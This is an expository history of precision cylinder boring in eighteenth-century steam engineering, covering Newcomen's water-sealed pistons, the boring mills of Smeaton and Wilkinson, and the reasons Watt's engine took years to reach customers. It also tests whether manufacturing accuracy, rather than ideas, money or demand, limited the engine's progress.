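# Precision boring and machine tools in steam engineering, and the comparable limit in chip fabrication

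## Steam engine cylinders before 1775

Boring is the enlarging and truing of an existing hole, such as the inside of a cast cylinder, with a cutting tool. It matters in economic history because eighteenth-century steam engines drew their power from a piston moving in a large metal cylinder. The question is whether the engine's progress was limited by ideas or by how accurately workshops could make its parts. The usual evidence that workshops were the limit is the story of James Watt, a Scottish instrument maker. In 1765 Watt thought of the separate condenser, a vessel apart from the cylinder where the steam condenses, so that the cylinder can stay hot. But his engines reached customers only in 1776, after the ironmaster John Wilkinson had built a machine that could bore a large iron cylinder nearly true. The Science Museum Group, in *Cast iron boring bar and boring head*, goes as far as to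 say that the success of Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton "depended entirely" on the ability to make such cylinders.

People make similar claims about the machine tools of Henry Maudslay and his successors. A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes metal by guiding the cutting tool or the work mechanically instead of by hand. People also make these claims about the machines that print the finest layers of computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Engines older than Watt's are the place to start testing the idea, because they ran for more than sixty years on cylinders that were far from perfectly round and straight.

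Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. According to *Newcomen Engine* in Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, they also refilled the pool that drove the furnace blowers at the Coalbrookdale ironworks. The engines burned coal and were built with iron, so a better engine could lead to more coal and iron, and therefore more engines.

### How Newcomen's engine worked

Thomas Newcomen sold iron tools to the English tin mines, where he saw how much the owners spent on lifting water with horses. He and John Calley, a plumber, worked for ten years on a machine to replace the horses, and in 1712 they set an engine to work at Dudley Castle in Staffordshire. This account comes from *Short Description of the Fire- and Air-Machine at the Dannemora Mines* (1734) by Mårten Triewald, a Swedish engineer who knew both inventors and built engines with Calley's son near Newcastle. Triewald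 gives the Dudley cylinder as 21 inches across and 7 feet 10 inches high. The engine made twelve strokes a minute, each raising ten gallons of water from a mine 51 yards deep.

A heavy timber beam rocked on the wall of the engine house. Pump rods hung from its outer end down the shaft. A chain from the inner end held the piston in an upright, open-topped cylinder above the boiler. The rods outweighed the piston, so the beam came to rest with the piston at the top.

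To begin a stroke, the engineman, or later the engine's own valve gear, let steam from the boiler into the cylinder. The falling pump rods raised the piston, since the steam was barely above atmospheric pressure, and the rising piston drew the steam in after it. The steam valve then closed, and another valve let in a jet of cold water that condensed the steam, leaving a near vacuum under the piston. Atmospheric pressure on the top drove the piston down and raised the rods with their load of water. Fresh steam then broke the vacuum and cleared the spent water through a pipe at the bottom, and the piston rose again.

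Newcomen's engine worked because a jet of cold water was sprayed inside the cylinder, and according to Triewald the idea came from a flawed casting. By his account, Newcomen and Calley had worked for ten years and were still cooling their model from outside, with water in a lead jacket around the cylinder. Someone had mended a flaw in the metal with tin solder. Steam melted the solder, cold water burst in, and the sudden vacuum snapped the piston's chain and smashed the bottom of the cylinder. Triewald saw providence in this and wrote more than twenty years after the event, so the details deserve some caution.

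The atmosphere pushed the piston, so the force on it was its area multiplied by the difference in pressure between its two faces. Full atmospheric pressure is about 14.7 pounds per square inch. Rolt and Allen (1977), in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen*, calculate from Newcomen's own rule of thumb that he counted on about 9½ pounds per square inch after friction and losses, which comes to about 3,300 pounds on the 21-inch piston.

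Air that leaks past the rim of the piston reduces that figure. Cold water condenses steam but not air, which stays under the piston and keeps pressing upward. The next charge of steam then has to blow the air out, which uses more steam and therefore more coal. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Steam-Engine* (1797) described both losses for air that entered the cylinder dissolved in water, and leaked air behaves the same way. Newcomen encountered an extreme form of this problem early on. Air carried in with the steam built up stroke by stroke until the engine stopped, which enginemen called "wind-logging". He fixed it by adding a small outlet valve through which the incoming steam expelled the air.

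Even a narrow gap around a large piston has a large total area. A tenth of an inch of clearance all the way round a 28-inch piston, the largest anyone had built by 1717, leaves an opening of nearly nine square inches, the same area as a hole more than three inches across.

### Water, leather and hemp

Newcomen could not eliminate such gaps by fitting the metal more closely, so he arranged for water to leak through them instead of air. On the engine at Dannemora in Sweden, which had a 36-inch cylinder, Triewald put thick felt around the rim of the piston and kept six inches of cold water on top. A tap from the overhead tank replaced lost water, and another pipe drained any surplus when the piston rose. Triewald expected some water to leak past the piston's edge, and described the waste pipe at the foot of the cylinder as an outlet for this water and the spray water.

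Water makes a good seal here because it is about 800 times as dense as air, so the same pressure drives it through a given gap at roughly a twenty-fifth of the speed. Water that leaks through also keeps its volume, whereas air expands to fill the vacuum.

A packing around the piston helped the water make a seal. Newcomen first used a leather disc with its edge turned up against the cylinder wall, like a very large cup washer. The upturned part soon wore off, and he was delighted to find that the remaining edge of the leather sealed well against the metal. Later builders cast the piston with a raised ring on top, three inches smaller in diameter than the piston. They rammed coils of soft hemp into the space between the ring and the wall and held the hemp down with weights. Water kept the hemp pliable. Leather also has to be kept wet, and Pointon and Pointon (2018), in *Building a 21st Century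 Newcomen Engine*, store the piston of a modern replica in a bucket of water between runs so that its seal does not dry out.

This arrangement worked only if the bore was not too irregular, though no surviving account gives a figure for the limit. Rolt and Allen argue, against the common belief, that the water could not make up for a seriously irregular cylinder, because too much of it would run past the piston and condense the incoming steam, leaving a poor vacuum or none.

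Engineers distinguish accuracy, which is how closely a part matches its intended shape or size, from tolerance, which is how much error its use allows. Newcomen's cylinders had poor accuracy, but his design had a wide tolerance, partly because it was already so wasteful. The cold water on the piston must have chilled the cylinder wall, but the spray chilled it at every stroke anyway, and according to Britannica most of the steam went to reheating the metal. Water on the piston would hardly have suited a cylinder meant to stay hot, like Watt's.

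In the early years, steam supply limited the size of these engines, not the accuracy of boring. Around 1717 the Ridley family, coal owners near Newcastle, asked for an engine with a 33-inch cylinder. The inventors, Newcomen and Calley, refused because the boiler of the 28-inch engine could scarcely keep up. They believed, wrongly, that a boiler's output depended on how much water it held, when it depends on the surface the fire heats. Triewald, who understood boilers better, offered to build the engine himself. Once engineers had learned to raise enough steam, cylinders grew quickly. Rolt and Allen record a 70-inch engine at a Cornish mine in 1753, and eight engines in Cornwall with cylinders of more than 60 inches by 1769, before anyone could bore a cylinder that size accurately.

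### How founders and smiths made the cylinders

Founders cast the cylinder around a core, which left a rough and only approximately round hole that later work had to correct. The first engines had cylinders of brass or of copper mixed with tin, according to *Boring*, an early article in the Encyclopaedia Britannica, and cast iron later replaced these metals. The cylinders were cast by makers of other goods, and the one at Dudley Castle probably came from Richard Saunders, a bell-founder at Bromsgrove. Rolt and Allen write that no machine could cut the inside, so workmen had to trim and smooth it by hand. The 1797 Britannica describes the cylinder of a Newcomen engine as "bored very truly and smoothly", but it was published two decades after Wilkinson's machine and is not evidence of how cylinders were finished in 1712.

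Boring machines for cylinders came into use in the following decades, though Grace's Guide's *Early Boring Mills* says little is known about them. According to one surviving account, in 1734 Richard Ford of the Coalbrookdale Company ordered a bar for the firm's new boring mill from a Bristol smith who forged anchors. He specified wrought iron, 12 feet long and a full 3 inches thick, square for six inches at one end and round for the rest, and "as true as may be". The company's earlier bars, probably of cast iron, had kept breaking. The demand for a true bar suggests that a cutting head slid along it, since a bar that only turned a head fixed at its tip would have little need to be true.

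Ford's dimensions also show how hard the job was. Wrought iron has a stiffness of about 28 million pounds per square inch. A round wrought-iron bar 12 feet long and 3 inches thick, gripped firmly at one end and free at the other, droops about an inch under its own weight, even without a cutting head. If bearings hold it at both ends, it sags about a tenth of an inch in the middle. A cutter at the free end of such a bar therefore drops until it rests on the casting, so it doesn't stay centred in the cylinder to cut a true circle.

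Gun founders had run into the same difficulty and found a way around it. They had once cast barrels hollow and smoothed the inside with cutters, but the cavity came out pitted and uneven, and its axis seldom matched the axis of the gun. They switched to casting the barrel solid and boring into it while the barrel turned, so the tool had no crooked hole to follow. This improvement is usually credited to Johan Maritz, in 1715. Engine builders could not copy it because the iron needed to fill a cylinder 72 inches wide and nine feet long weighs about fifty tons, and they would have had to melt all of it and then cut it away.

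### Smeaton's mill at Carron

John Smeaton was perhaps the best-equipped man in Britain to improve cylinder boring. He had made scientific instruments before he turned to lighthouses, bridges and mills, and in 1769 he designed a boring mill for the Carron ironworks near Falkirk in Scotland. Boring guns and boring engine cylinders were still closely related work. The Royal Society's *Boring mill, Dunipace, Falkirk*, a drawing Smeaton signed in 1770, shows a mill for cylinders at the top of the sheet and one for guns below it.

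The fullest short description accompanies the Science Museum Group's *Working model of Smeaton's boring mill, 1770*. A waterwheel turned a long bar, either directly or through gears that gave two more speeds. The bar ended in a round head with cutting tools set in its rim. Workmen mounted the cast cylinder on a trolley that ran on rails. Men at a windlass then hauled the trolley by a chain so that the cylinder passed over the spinning head.

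Nothing supported the head, and the bar had only a loose bearing even at the driven end, so the head lay on the floor of the cylinder and cut mainly there. The casting was its only guide, so the head followed any bends or dips in the rough hole. The trolley and its load also had little or no rigidity. To even out the cut, the men bored each cylinder in four settings, turning it 90 degrees between them so that each quarter of the wall was at the bottom for one setting.

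Sources conflict about what supported the head. Grace's Guide's *John Smeaton*, which cites the engineer John Farey's 1827 treatise, describes a counterbalanced carriage on wheels that travelled inside the bore and took the weight of the head. If the counterweight worked well, the four settings are hard to explain, so perhaps it relieved only part of the load. In both descriptions the cutters rise and fall with the casting's errors, because a carriage inside the bore also has to run on the rough casting.

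A bore is round if every slice across it is a circle, straight if the centres of those slices lie on one line, and the right size if it has the intended diameter along its whole length. It can have one of these properties without the others, as a bent pipe can be perfectly round. Smeaton's four settings helped with roundness, though four overlapping cuts from four directions leave a shape closer to a square with very blunt corners than to a circle. They did nothing for straightness, because the head followed the casting at every pass. The diameter also varied wherever the head rode up or cut deeper.

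Some of these faults mattered more than others in a Newcomen engine. If the bore was half an inch too wide all the way down, the builder made a wider piston. A gentle bend did little harm because the piston was shallow and hung from a chain. A bore that changed shape along the stroke caused more trouble, because hemp packed to fit the top of the cylinder would leave a gap or jam against the wall lower down.

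E. A. Forward, in his 1924 history of these machines, judged the Carron mill by no means satisfactory, according to Grace's Guide, but it was good enough for the engines of its day. Carron made the 72-inch cylinder for the pumping engine that Smeaton built at Chacewater in Cornwall in 1775, the most powerful engine yet built. It also made the main parts of a 66-inch engine that began draining the docks at Kronstadt in Russia in 1777. That engine's cylinder was presumably bored on this mill, and Farey found the engine still working satisfactorily in 1819, 42 years later.

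### Three questions for each case

In hindsight, almost any delay in a technology can be blamed on a lack of accuracy, so that explanation needs a test it could fail. The same three questions can test it for a steam engine cylinder, a lathe or a chip-printing machine.

Newcomen's engine fails one test of whether accuracy was the limit, which is whether engineers had a workable design before anyone could make it well. For ten years he lacked the cold-water spray, and once he had it, bell-founders and men with hand tools could make what he needed. Passing the test would not prove that accuracy was the limit, since good designs go unused for many reasons.

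The strongest evidence that more accurate boring improved performance would come from putting a truer cylinder into an otherwise unchanged engine and measuring the coal it burned. Such evidence is scarce because the people who improve the making usually improve the design in the same years, as Smeaton did. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* credits him with raising the average duty of these engines (the millions of pounds of water raised one foot for each bushel of coal burned) from 7 to about 10. He had the Carron boring mill, but he had also run trials on an experimental engine and, according to *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, found better seals and a better way of working the valves. Nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the mill.

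Money, skill, materials or demand might explain the delay just as well as a lack of accurate boring. Money mattered from the start, as the Ridleys had agreed to pay £400 a year just for permission to use Newcomen's engine. Skill is harder to separate from accuracy. If a patient craftsman could have made the part by hand at some price, the obstacle was cost, and a better machine helped by making the part cheaper. It is fair to say that accuracy itself was missing only if no amount of money would have bought the part. Materials could fail regardless of the boring, and some early cylinders needed replacing within Newcomen's lifetime because of casting flaws.

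Demand may be the strongest rival explanation for the early engines, because the price of coal decided how much an owner cared about waste. In Cornwall, where fuel economy was crucial, engineers built to a higher standard than in the north of England. After the government lifted the duty on coal there in 1741, engineers put up more than sixty engines in under forty years, although cylinder boring changed little. Collieries could burn coal they could not sell. At Caprington in the west of Scotland, the owners ordered another Newcomen engine in 1811, thirty-five years after Watt's first engines had reached customers. It cost £352 and ran for ninety years. National Museums Scotland, in *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain's industrial revolution*, suggests that the owners had so much coal that efficiency was less of a concern.

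## Wilkinson's boring mill of 1775

The cutting head of Smeaton's mill at Carron rode on the rough casting, so each bore repeated the casting's bends and dips. John Wilkinson, who ran an ironworks at Bersham near Wrexham in north Wales, fixed this in about 1775 by passing a heavy boring bar through the cylinder and holding the bar in a bearing at each end. The bar turned inside the stationary cylinder.

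Wilkinson also had a boring machine for guns at Bersham, in which the casting turned and the bar stayed still. His cylinder mill worked the opposite way, with a turning bar, according to Grace's Guide's summary of Forward's history of these machines. Many accounts merge the two. The reference publisher EBSCO describes a patented mill in which cylinders or cannon turned around a fixed bar, and dates Watt's discovery of its merits to 1770. But Wilkinson's patent dates from January 1774 and its title mentions only iron guns, and he bored his first cylinder for Watt in 1775.

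### The gun machine

In the late 1760s or early 1770s, Wilkinson or one of his employees had the idea of casting iron guns solid and then boring them out, according to *Wilkinson Bicentenary* (Clarke, Grenter and colleagues, 2008). In 1773 Wilkinson sent three guns, at his own expense, to the Board of Ordnance, which tested artillery for the government at Woolwich. The Board found them better than guns made in the usual way.

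The founders cast each gun upright in a pit. Workmen opened a hole in the solid metal with larger and larger drills until it could fit a boring bar with blades set in slots. A waterwheel then spun the gun while men cranked the bar into the muzzle from a bench alongside. Johan Maritz had bored turning barrels some sixty years earlier, so it is unclear how much of the method was new. The government later overturned Wilkinson's patent in the national interest.

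Spinning the gun keeps the hole centred on the gun's axis. Every point of the metal moves in a circle around that axis, so a blade held still cuts a circle centred on it. If the bar holding the blade bends sideways, the circle is the wrong size, but its centre does not move.

Wilkinson passed the boring bar through the cylinder and supported it at both ends. He could do this because a steam engine's cylinder is open at both ends until the builder bolts on its bottom. A gun is closed at the breech, so the bar can enter only from the muzzle and its far end has no support. Spinning the cylinder instead of the bar would have been awkward, because a cylinder 8 feet long with a 50-inch bore and a wall an inch thick weighs nearly two tons without its flanges. It is also a thin shell, with no solid middle to hold it by.

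Clarke and colleagues think that Wilkinson's experience with guns prepared him well to make cylinders for Watt. That is likely, since his men already knew how to cut large iron castings with water power. But the gun patent did not contain the solution to Watt's problem.

### The cylinder mill step by step

A plan by John Gilpin, which survives among Boulton and Watt's papers in Birmingham, shows the layout of the cylinder mill. Model makers used it to build a one-twelfth scale replica, which the Science Museum Group's *Model, scale 1:12 of Bersham boring mill 1775* describes in detail. The plan gives no heights, so the makers filled these in from Smeaton's drawings of the Carron mill and from other machines of the time. The positions of the parts in the replica are therefore more reliable than their exact shapes.

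A waterwheel stood between two walls, with a boring bar on each side of it. The wheel's gearing drove a large toothed wheel wedged onto the squared end of the bar. Both ends of the bar turned in bearings. Workmen laid the cylinder around the bar in heavy timber cradles and chained it down. To get it there, they probably removed the timbers that carried the outer bearing and slid the cylinder over the end of the bar, though this is the model makers' assumption.

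The cutters sat in the rim of a round head, which turned with the bar but could also slide along it. The bar was hollow, with a long slot in its side. A rod inside it gripped the head through the slot, so pushing the rod moved the head through the cylinder. A crosspiece on the rod's outer end rested on two wooden beams and kept the rod from turning. The outer end also carried a rack, a straight bar with teeth. A weighted lever turned a pinion, a small gear wheel that meshed with the rack and moved the rod.

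Because the weight pushed with a steady force, the head would have slowed wherever the cutters met hard iron. A screw drives the head at a fixed rate, and later makers who copied Wilkinson's principle switched to screws turned by gears. The head advanced about a sixteenth of an inch for each turn of the bar, so an 8-foot cylinder needed about 1,500 turns for one pass. The workmen made three passes, two rough and one fine.

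The plan also shows rails, a truck and a heavy lathe with a hollow spindle. The Science Museum Group presumes that the rails and truck belonged to an older mill of Smeaton's type, and that the lathe's spindle once held the end of that mill's boring bar. If so, Wilkinson had worked with the old arrangement and replaced it in the same building.

### The surviving bar

The Science Museum holds a bar, reportedly from Bersham, that the Science Museum Group dates to about 1775 and describes as part of Wilkinson's cylinder mill, although in the same catalogue entry the parts are described as "allegedly" from his works. The bar is about 18 feet long according to its own entry, but roughly 15 feet long and 12 inches thick according to the entry for the model. Its brass-lined bearings are 8¼ and 9¾ inches across.

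The parts that came with the bar include a spindle with a square screw thread, five gear wheels and iron hand wheels. These suit a screw feed better than the rack and weighted lever of the model. Someone may have altered the machine after 1775, or the bar may come from a later one, since Clarke and colleagues report that Bersham built new steam-driven boring machines between 1775 and 1790. The bar is good evidence of how thick and heavy these bars were, but it may not be the one that bored Watt's first cylinders. The museum at Bersham has another bar, which archaeologists dug up at the ironworks, but it was for boring guns.

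### Why the bore came out straight

A cutter fixed in the head stays at the same distance from the middle of the bar, so its tip traces a circle as the bar turns. As the head slides along the bar, the tip traces more circles, all centred on the line between the two bearings. As long as the chains hold the casting still, it does not affect where that line runs.

In 1827 John Farey called the bar "a sort of ruler" for the cutter. He wrote that the machine would bore a casting straight and true, however crooked it was, provided there was enough metal to cut away. The founder therefore had to cast the wall thick enough to allow for errors in the casting.

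The bar had to be straight and round, and the head had to fit it closely. A permanently bent bar would still have bored a round hole on a straight line, because the bend turned with the bar and each cutter stayed the same distance from the axis throughout a turn. But the bore would have been wider or narrower at the bend than elsewhere. A loose head could tilt or shift as it cut.

This moved the difficult work from the inside of every cylinder to the outside of one bar. A workman can see the outside of a bar, measure it with calipers and file down the high places. He has to do this only once, and the bar can then guide the cutters through any number of cylinders. How Wilkinson trued his bar is uncertain. The Bersham plan includes a lathe with a long wooden bed that he might have used, but the Science Museum Group thinks the machinery on that side of the waterwheel was installed later.

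Other ironmasters also had the materials and power that this required. A solid iron bar 15 feet long and 12 inches thick weighs under two and a half tons. In August 1775 a French officer visiting Bersham saw the founders pour a single gun from four furnaces, each holding a ton of iron. Carron was also casting guns and very large cylinders, so Smeaton could probably have obtained such a bar in 1769.

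Wilkinson's contribution was an idea, which complicates the claim that ideas were plentiful and accuracy was scarce. Before 1775 people knew how a better steam engine should work but not how to bore its cylinder. This may be partly because there was little demand. Newcomen engines ran well enough on cylinders from Carron, so Smeaton had little reason to look for anything better.

### The errors that remained

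A solid cast-iron bar 12 inches thick and 15 feet long, held at its ends, sags under its own weight by about a fortieth of an inch in the middle, compared with about a tenth for the thinner Coalbrookdale bar of 1734. The bar always sags downwards as it turns, so the cutters trace circles centred on a slightly curved line. Only the part of that curve inside the cylinder affects the bore. In an 8-foot cylinder near the middle of the bar, the bore would bow by about a hundredth of an inch, which would hardly affect a shallow piston.

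The cylinder's own weight was a bigger problem. Wilkinson chained the cylinder on its side to bore it, and in that position it tended to flatten into an oval. The mill cut a round hole in the flattened cylinder, so when the workmen took off the chains and stood it up, the metal sprang back and the hole became slightly oval. Grace's Guide lists this distortion, which the clamping made worse, among the defects of all horizontal mills.

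A 50-inch cylinder with a wall an inch thick, resting on a single line along its bottom, would flatten under its own weight by an estimated four hundredths of an inch. Curved cradles and stiff end flanges would reduce this, but nobody can now say by how much. For the same wall thickness, the flattening grows with the fourth power of the diameter, so a 72-inch cylinder would flatten about four times as much.

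Iron chips also collected at the bottom of the cylinder. The cutters had to pass through them on every turn, which could scratch the surface or jolt the head.

### The shilling and the sixpence

Two often-quoted claims about the accuracy of these cylinders come from the partners who were selling the engines. Boulton wrote in 1776 that Wilkinson had bored several cylinders "almost without error", and that the 50-inch one the partners had put up at Tipton, in the Staffordshire coalfield, did "not err the thickness of an old shilling in any part".

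In a letter to Smeaton, Watt promised that the error "upon a 72 inch cylinder" would be no more than "the thickness of a thin sixpence in the worst part". He was promising what Wilkinson could do, and he does not say that anyone had measured such a cylinder. Clarke and colleagues, like many writers, quote the promise as a remark about what Wilkinson was able to bore. Smeaton would have understood the significance of the size, because his Chacewater engine also had a 72 inch cylinder.

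A new shilling was about 0.045 inches thick on average. The Royal Mint cut 62 shillings from a troy pound of sterling silver, so each weighed about 6 grams, and the coin was about an inch across. Some modern accounts give its thickness as a tenth of an inch, but a shilling that thick would have weighed more than twice as much. The same calculation gives about 0.033 inches for a sixpence. Both men chose worn coins, an "old" shilling and a "thin" sixpence. If wear had removed a fifth of the silver, the shilling would have been about 0.036 inches thick and the sixpence about 0.026 inches.

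Boulton claimed an error of about four hundredths of an inch on a 50-inch cylinder, which is plausible given how far such a cylinder could flatten in the mill. Watt's promise was much bolder, since he allowed a smaller error on a cylinder that flattened more easily. Neither man explained how he measured the error or whether it was in the radius or the diameter.

Boulton and Watt's orders are better evidence of the quality of Wilkinson's cylinders than their letters. The firm let customers buy the boiler, piston and piston rods wherever they liked, but usually recommended that Wilkinson make the cylinder and sometimes insisted on it. Over the following twenty years, most of its cylinders came from Wilkinson's works at Bersham. The firm would have had little reason to favor him if other founders could have supplied cylinders as good.

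### What a gap costs

The area of a narrow gap around a piston is close to the piston's circumference multiplied by the width of the gap. For a 50-inch piston with a gap of 0.05 inches, slightly more than a new shilling, it is

π × 50 × 0.05 ≈ 7.9 square inches.

In Watt's engine steam pressed on the top of the piston and the space below was a near vacuum, so a leak both wasted steam and spoiled the vacuum. Even Wilkinson's boring could not make a bare metal piston tight. As a rule of thumb, the flow of steam through an opening into a much lower pressure, in pounds per second, is the steam pressure in pounds per square inch times the area in square inches, divided by 70. At atmospheric pressure, a gap of 7.9 square inches would pass up to about 1.7 pounds of steam a second. A 50-inch cylinder with a 7-foot stroke holds about 3.5 pounds, so with nothing in the gap the engine could lose a whole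 cylinder of steam in about two seconds.

That calculation assumes a gap all the way round the piston. In an oval cylinder, a round piston that just fits the shortest diameter leaves a crescent-shaped gap on each side. Watt had complained of an earlier 18-inch cylinder whose longest diameter was, at the worst place, three-eighths of an inch more than its shortest. Its crescents add up to about 5.3 square inches, or 2 per cent of the piston's area. In a 50-inch cylinder that is oval by 0.05 inches, they add up to about 2 square inches, or 0.1 per cent, so for the same force on the piston the new cylinder had about a twentieth of the gap.

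The hemp packing around the piston filled most of this gap in either cylinder. Dionysius Lardner's *The Steam Engine Explained and Illustrated* (1840) describes Watt's arrangement. The piston had a groove 2 inches wide around its edge, packed with soft rope. Screws pulled down a cover that squeezed the rope, and the curved bottom of the groove forced it outwards against the cylinder wall, which the metal edge of the piston never touched. A funnel at the top of the cylinder let in melted tallow.

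How well hemp packing seals depends on how far it has to move in and out as the piston travels. In the oval 18-inch cylinder, the wall was three-sixteenths of an inch further from the centre along the long axis than along the short one. In a 50-inch cylinder oval by 0.05 inches, the difference is a fortieth of an inch. Hemp could have fitted an oval that was the same all the way down. But Watt complained about the worst place in his cylinder, so its shape changed along its length, and packing that sealed at one height would have leaked or jammed at another.

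Lardner writes that in a true cylinder the packing soon hardened and moulded itself to the bore, and that when it wore loose the engineman only had to tighten the screws. In earlier cylinders the piston quickly used up its tallow, ran dry and then leaked. Watt tried thickening the tallow with black lead (powdered graphite), but it wore the cylinder away. He no longer needed it once he had better-bored cylinders.

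## Why Watt's engine took eleven years to reach customers

John Wilkinson bored his first cylinder for James Watt in 1775, ten years after Watt thought of the engine that needed it. Watt's cylinders, which people often blame for the delay, were bad throughout those years, but he also ran short of money, lost his main backer to bankruptcy, spent much of his time surveying canals and struggled with other parts of the engine.

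### The separate condenser

In 1763 a professor at Glasgow College asked Watt, the college's instrument maker, to repair a model of a Newcomen engine. The model had a two-inch cylinder and a boiler about the size of a tea kettle, and it always stopped after a few strokes. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* attributes this to the thickness of the cylinder wall. An exact scale copy of the 48-inch original would have had a wall about a fiftieth of an inch thick, which was too fragile, so the model maker made it about five times thicker. Reheating that metal at every stroke took several times the cylinder's volume of steam, and the small boiler ran out.

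Watt also noticed how much heat the steam carried. When he piped steam into cold water, it brought about six times its own weight of water to the boil. Joseph Black, a professor at the college, explained that water takes in a great deal of heat as it turns to steam, without getting hotter, and gives that heat back when the steam condenses. Black called this latent heat.

Watt had to choose how much cold water to spray into the cylinder. A large spray condensed the steam well but chilled the cylinder. A small spray left the cylinder hot, but the condensed water was also hot, so it boiled when the pressure dropped. The resulting steam pushed up against the piston and weakened the stroke.

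On a Sunday walk in 1765, Watt realised that the steam could condense outside the cylinder, in a separate cold vessel with almost no air in it. A pipe with a valve would connect the two. When the valve opened, steam would rush into this condenser and turn to water there, so the cylinder could stay hot. However, the engine would need an extra pump to clear water and leaked air out of the condenser at every stroke.

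Newcomen had left the top of the cylinder open, and air cooled the wall. Watt then put a lid on the cylinder, ran the piston rod through a packed hole in the lid, and used steam instead of air to push the piston down. He also surrounded the cylinder with a jacket of steam. At the start of a stroke there was steam on both sides of the piston. The valve to the condenser opened, the pressure below the piston fell, and the steam above drove it down. Then that valve closed and steam entered below, which equalized the pressure, and the weight of the pump rods pulled the piston up again.

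### Why water could no longer seal the piston

Newcomen's layer of water on the piston would not work in Watt's engine. Cold water would have chilled the wall he was trying to keep hot, and hot water would have leaked into the low pressure under the piston and boiled there, as it had in the model.

A small amount of water entering the cylinder on each stroke could have roughly doubled the engine's steam use. Watt's first large trial engine had an 18-inch cylinder and a 5-foot stroke, so it held about a third of a pound of steam. The same weight of water, about a quarter of a pint, could pass through a hole a fifth of an inch across in about a second. If it all boiled, it would take as much heat from the cylinder as another third of a pound of steam could supply.

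Watt could not use Newcomen's leather packing either, because wet leather shrinks and hardens well below the temperature of steam. He had to find a packing that could stand the heat and fill whatever gap the cylinder maker had left, without water to help seal it. His engine wasted far less heat than Newcomen's but needed a much more accurate bore.

Watt may have been too strict about this. The economist F. M. Scherer argued in a 1965 article, summarised in *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, that the new design could probably have worked with Newcomen's seal if Watt had been less of a perfectionist. It would have been less efficient than the engine he eventually sold, but better than Newcomen's. Results from the Wheal Busy copper mine in Cornwall give this argument some support. Watt's engine there raised more water than a traditional engine for a third of the fuel cost, so an engine that used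 twice as much steam as Watt's would still have burned a third less coal than the traditional one.

A badly bored cylinder, however, could have leaked much more than a quarter of a pint. Before packing, the gaps in Watt's oval 18-inch cylinder had more than 150 times the area of that small hole. The packing would have had to close nearly all of that area. Otherwise, the leaked water would have turned to steam, filled the condenser and used up the saving in coal. Scherer's engine was possible, but it probably needed a better cylinder than Watt's.

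### Glasgow and Kinneil, 1765 to 1770

The workshops around Watt struggled to make even a small cylinder. His Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, in a passage reprinted by the New Zealand text archive NZETC, wrote that the cylinder of 1765 was "not bored, but hammered" because nobody in Glasgow could bore the simplest cylinder. Smiles was wrong to add that the equipment did not exist anywhere else, since the Coalbrookdale ironworks had set up a boring mill thirty years earlier.

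In November 1765 Watt sent drawings of a closed cylinder and piston to John Roebuck, who had founded the Carron ironworks and needed a stronger engine to drain his coal mines near Bo'ness. Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt* (1865) reports that Carron made the best cylinder it could, but the bore was so poor that Watt put the cylinder aside as useless. Smeaton did not design his boring mill for Carron until 1769. Watt had trouble with other parts too, and he told Roebuck that his main hindrance was always the "smith-work".

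In 1768 Watt built a larger model, with a cylinder seven or eight inches across. Mercury got into the cylinder and attacked the solder, but after about a month of repairs the model ran to Watt's satisfaction. He went to London that August to apply for a patent and lodged the description of the engine early in 1769. He could get parts for the model made fairly accurately, but the serious trouble started when he tried to build a full-sized engine.

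Watt built the engine in an outhouse behind Kinneil House, Roebuck's home, where nobody would see it. Carron cast the 18-inch cylinder. Watt was often away on other business and usually returned to find the workmen idle because they did not know what to do next. They finished in September 1769, after about six months, and Watt called the engine "a clumsy job".

The cylinder was a bad casting, almost useless, and probably the oval one Watt complained of. He wrapped the piston in cork, oiled rags, tow, old hat, paper and horse dung, but the engine still leaked. He rebuilt much of the engine and tried again, with no better result. Over the years he also tried cylinders of tin, wood and copper, and pistons of leather and asbestos.

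### Birmingham, 1774 to 1776

For about four years after the trials at Kinneil, the engine made little progress. Watt worked on canals, including the Monkland Canal near Glasgow, until the financial panic of 1772 stopped the work and left him without a job. Roebuck went bankrupt the next year, owing about £1,200 to Matthew Boulton, who owned the Soho works near Birmingham, a large factory for buttons, buckles and other metal goods. Boulton offered to take Roebuck's two-thirds share of the patent instead of the money. Minor Victorian Writers' *Boulton and Watt (III.)*, a reprint of other chapters from Smiles's biography, says the creditors gladly agreed because they thought the patent was worthless.

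Watt had the Kinneil engine taken apart and sent to Soho. He followed it in May 1774, after finishing a last canal survey in Scotland. Boulton's workmen reassembled the engine, and by November it was running better than it ever had. Watt wrote to his father that it "answers much better than any other that has yet been made".

In 1775 Boulton ordered an iron cylinder from Wilkinson, who bored it on his new mill. That year Parliament extended Watt's patent for 25 years, and in June Boulton and Watt formally became partners. Their first engines for customers started work in 1776. One was a pumping engine with a 50-inch cylinder at Bloomfield Colliery in Tipton, priced at £2,000, and another worked the bellows at one of Wilkinson's ironworks.

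### What Smeaton said about the workmen

Histories of machine tools often quote John Smeaton's verdict on Watt's engine. In the usual version, he said that neither the tools nor the workmen existed to make such a complex machine precisely enough. That would be strong evidence that the limits of workshops were delaying the engine, since Smeaton knew more than almost anyone about boring cylinders.

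Smeaton's remark goes back at least to Smiles's 1865 biography, which has a milder version. In it, Smeaton saw the first engine working at Soho and admired it, but predicted that it would fail because it was too complicated and too few workmen could make it in large numbers. Smiles, writing about ninety years later, did not mention tools in this passage or say where the story came from.

Letters from the time support only part of this account. Smeaton and Watt had met beside the Monkland Canal in 1770. ICE Museum Scotland's *Smeaton Legacy of an Innovator* quotes a letter in which Smeaton praised Watt's idea of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so he did not object to the principle. Masterton (2024), in *Smeaton vs Watt*, quotes a 1777 letter in which Boulton told Watt that Smeaton had visited their engine at Stratford-le-Bow and called it "a pretty engine" but too complex. Boulton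 had heard this second-hand. He added that Smeaton had given the man in charge money for drink, and that the next day the engine was almost broken to pieces.

Smeaton also had a rival engine to sell. He made 130 tests on an experimental engine at his home, and in 1772 he built an engine at Longbenton in Northumberland that was 25 per cent more efficient than any before it. In November 1776 Wilkinson warned Boulton and Watt that Smeaton was criticising their invention and claiming to have a better engine of the old type. Three years later, after a newspaper praised their engine, Smeaton wrote an anonymous letter arguing that their fee would make it the more expensive choice. By about 1783 he had accepted that Watt's engine was better.

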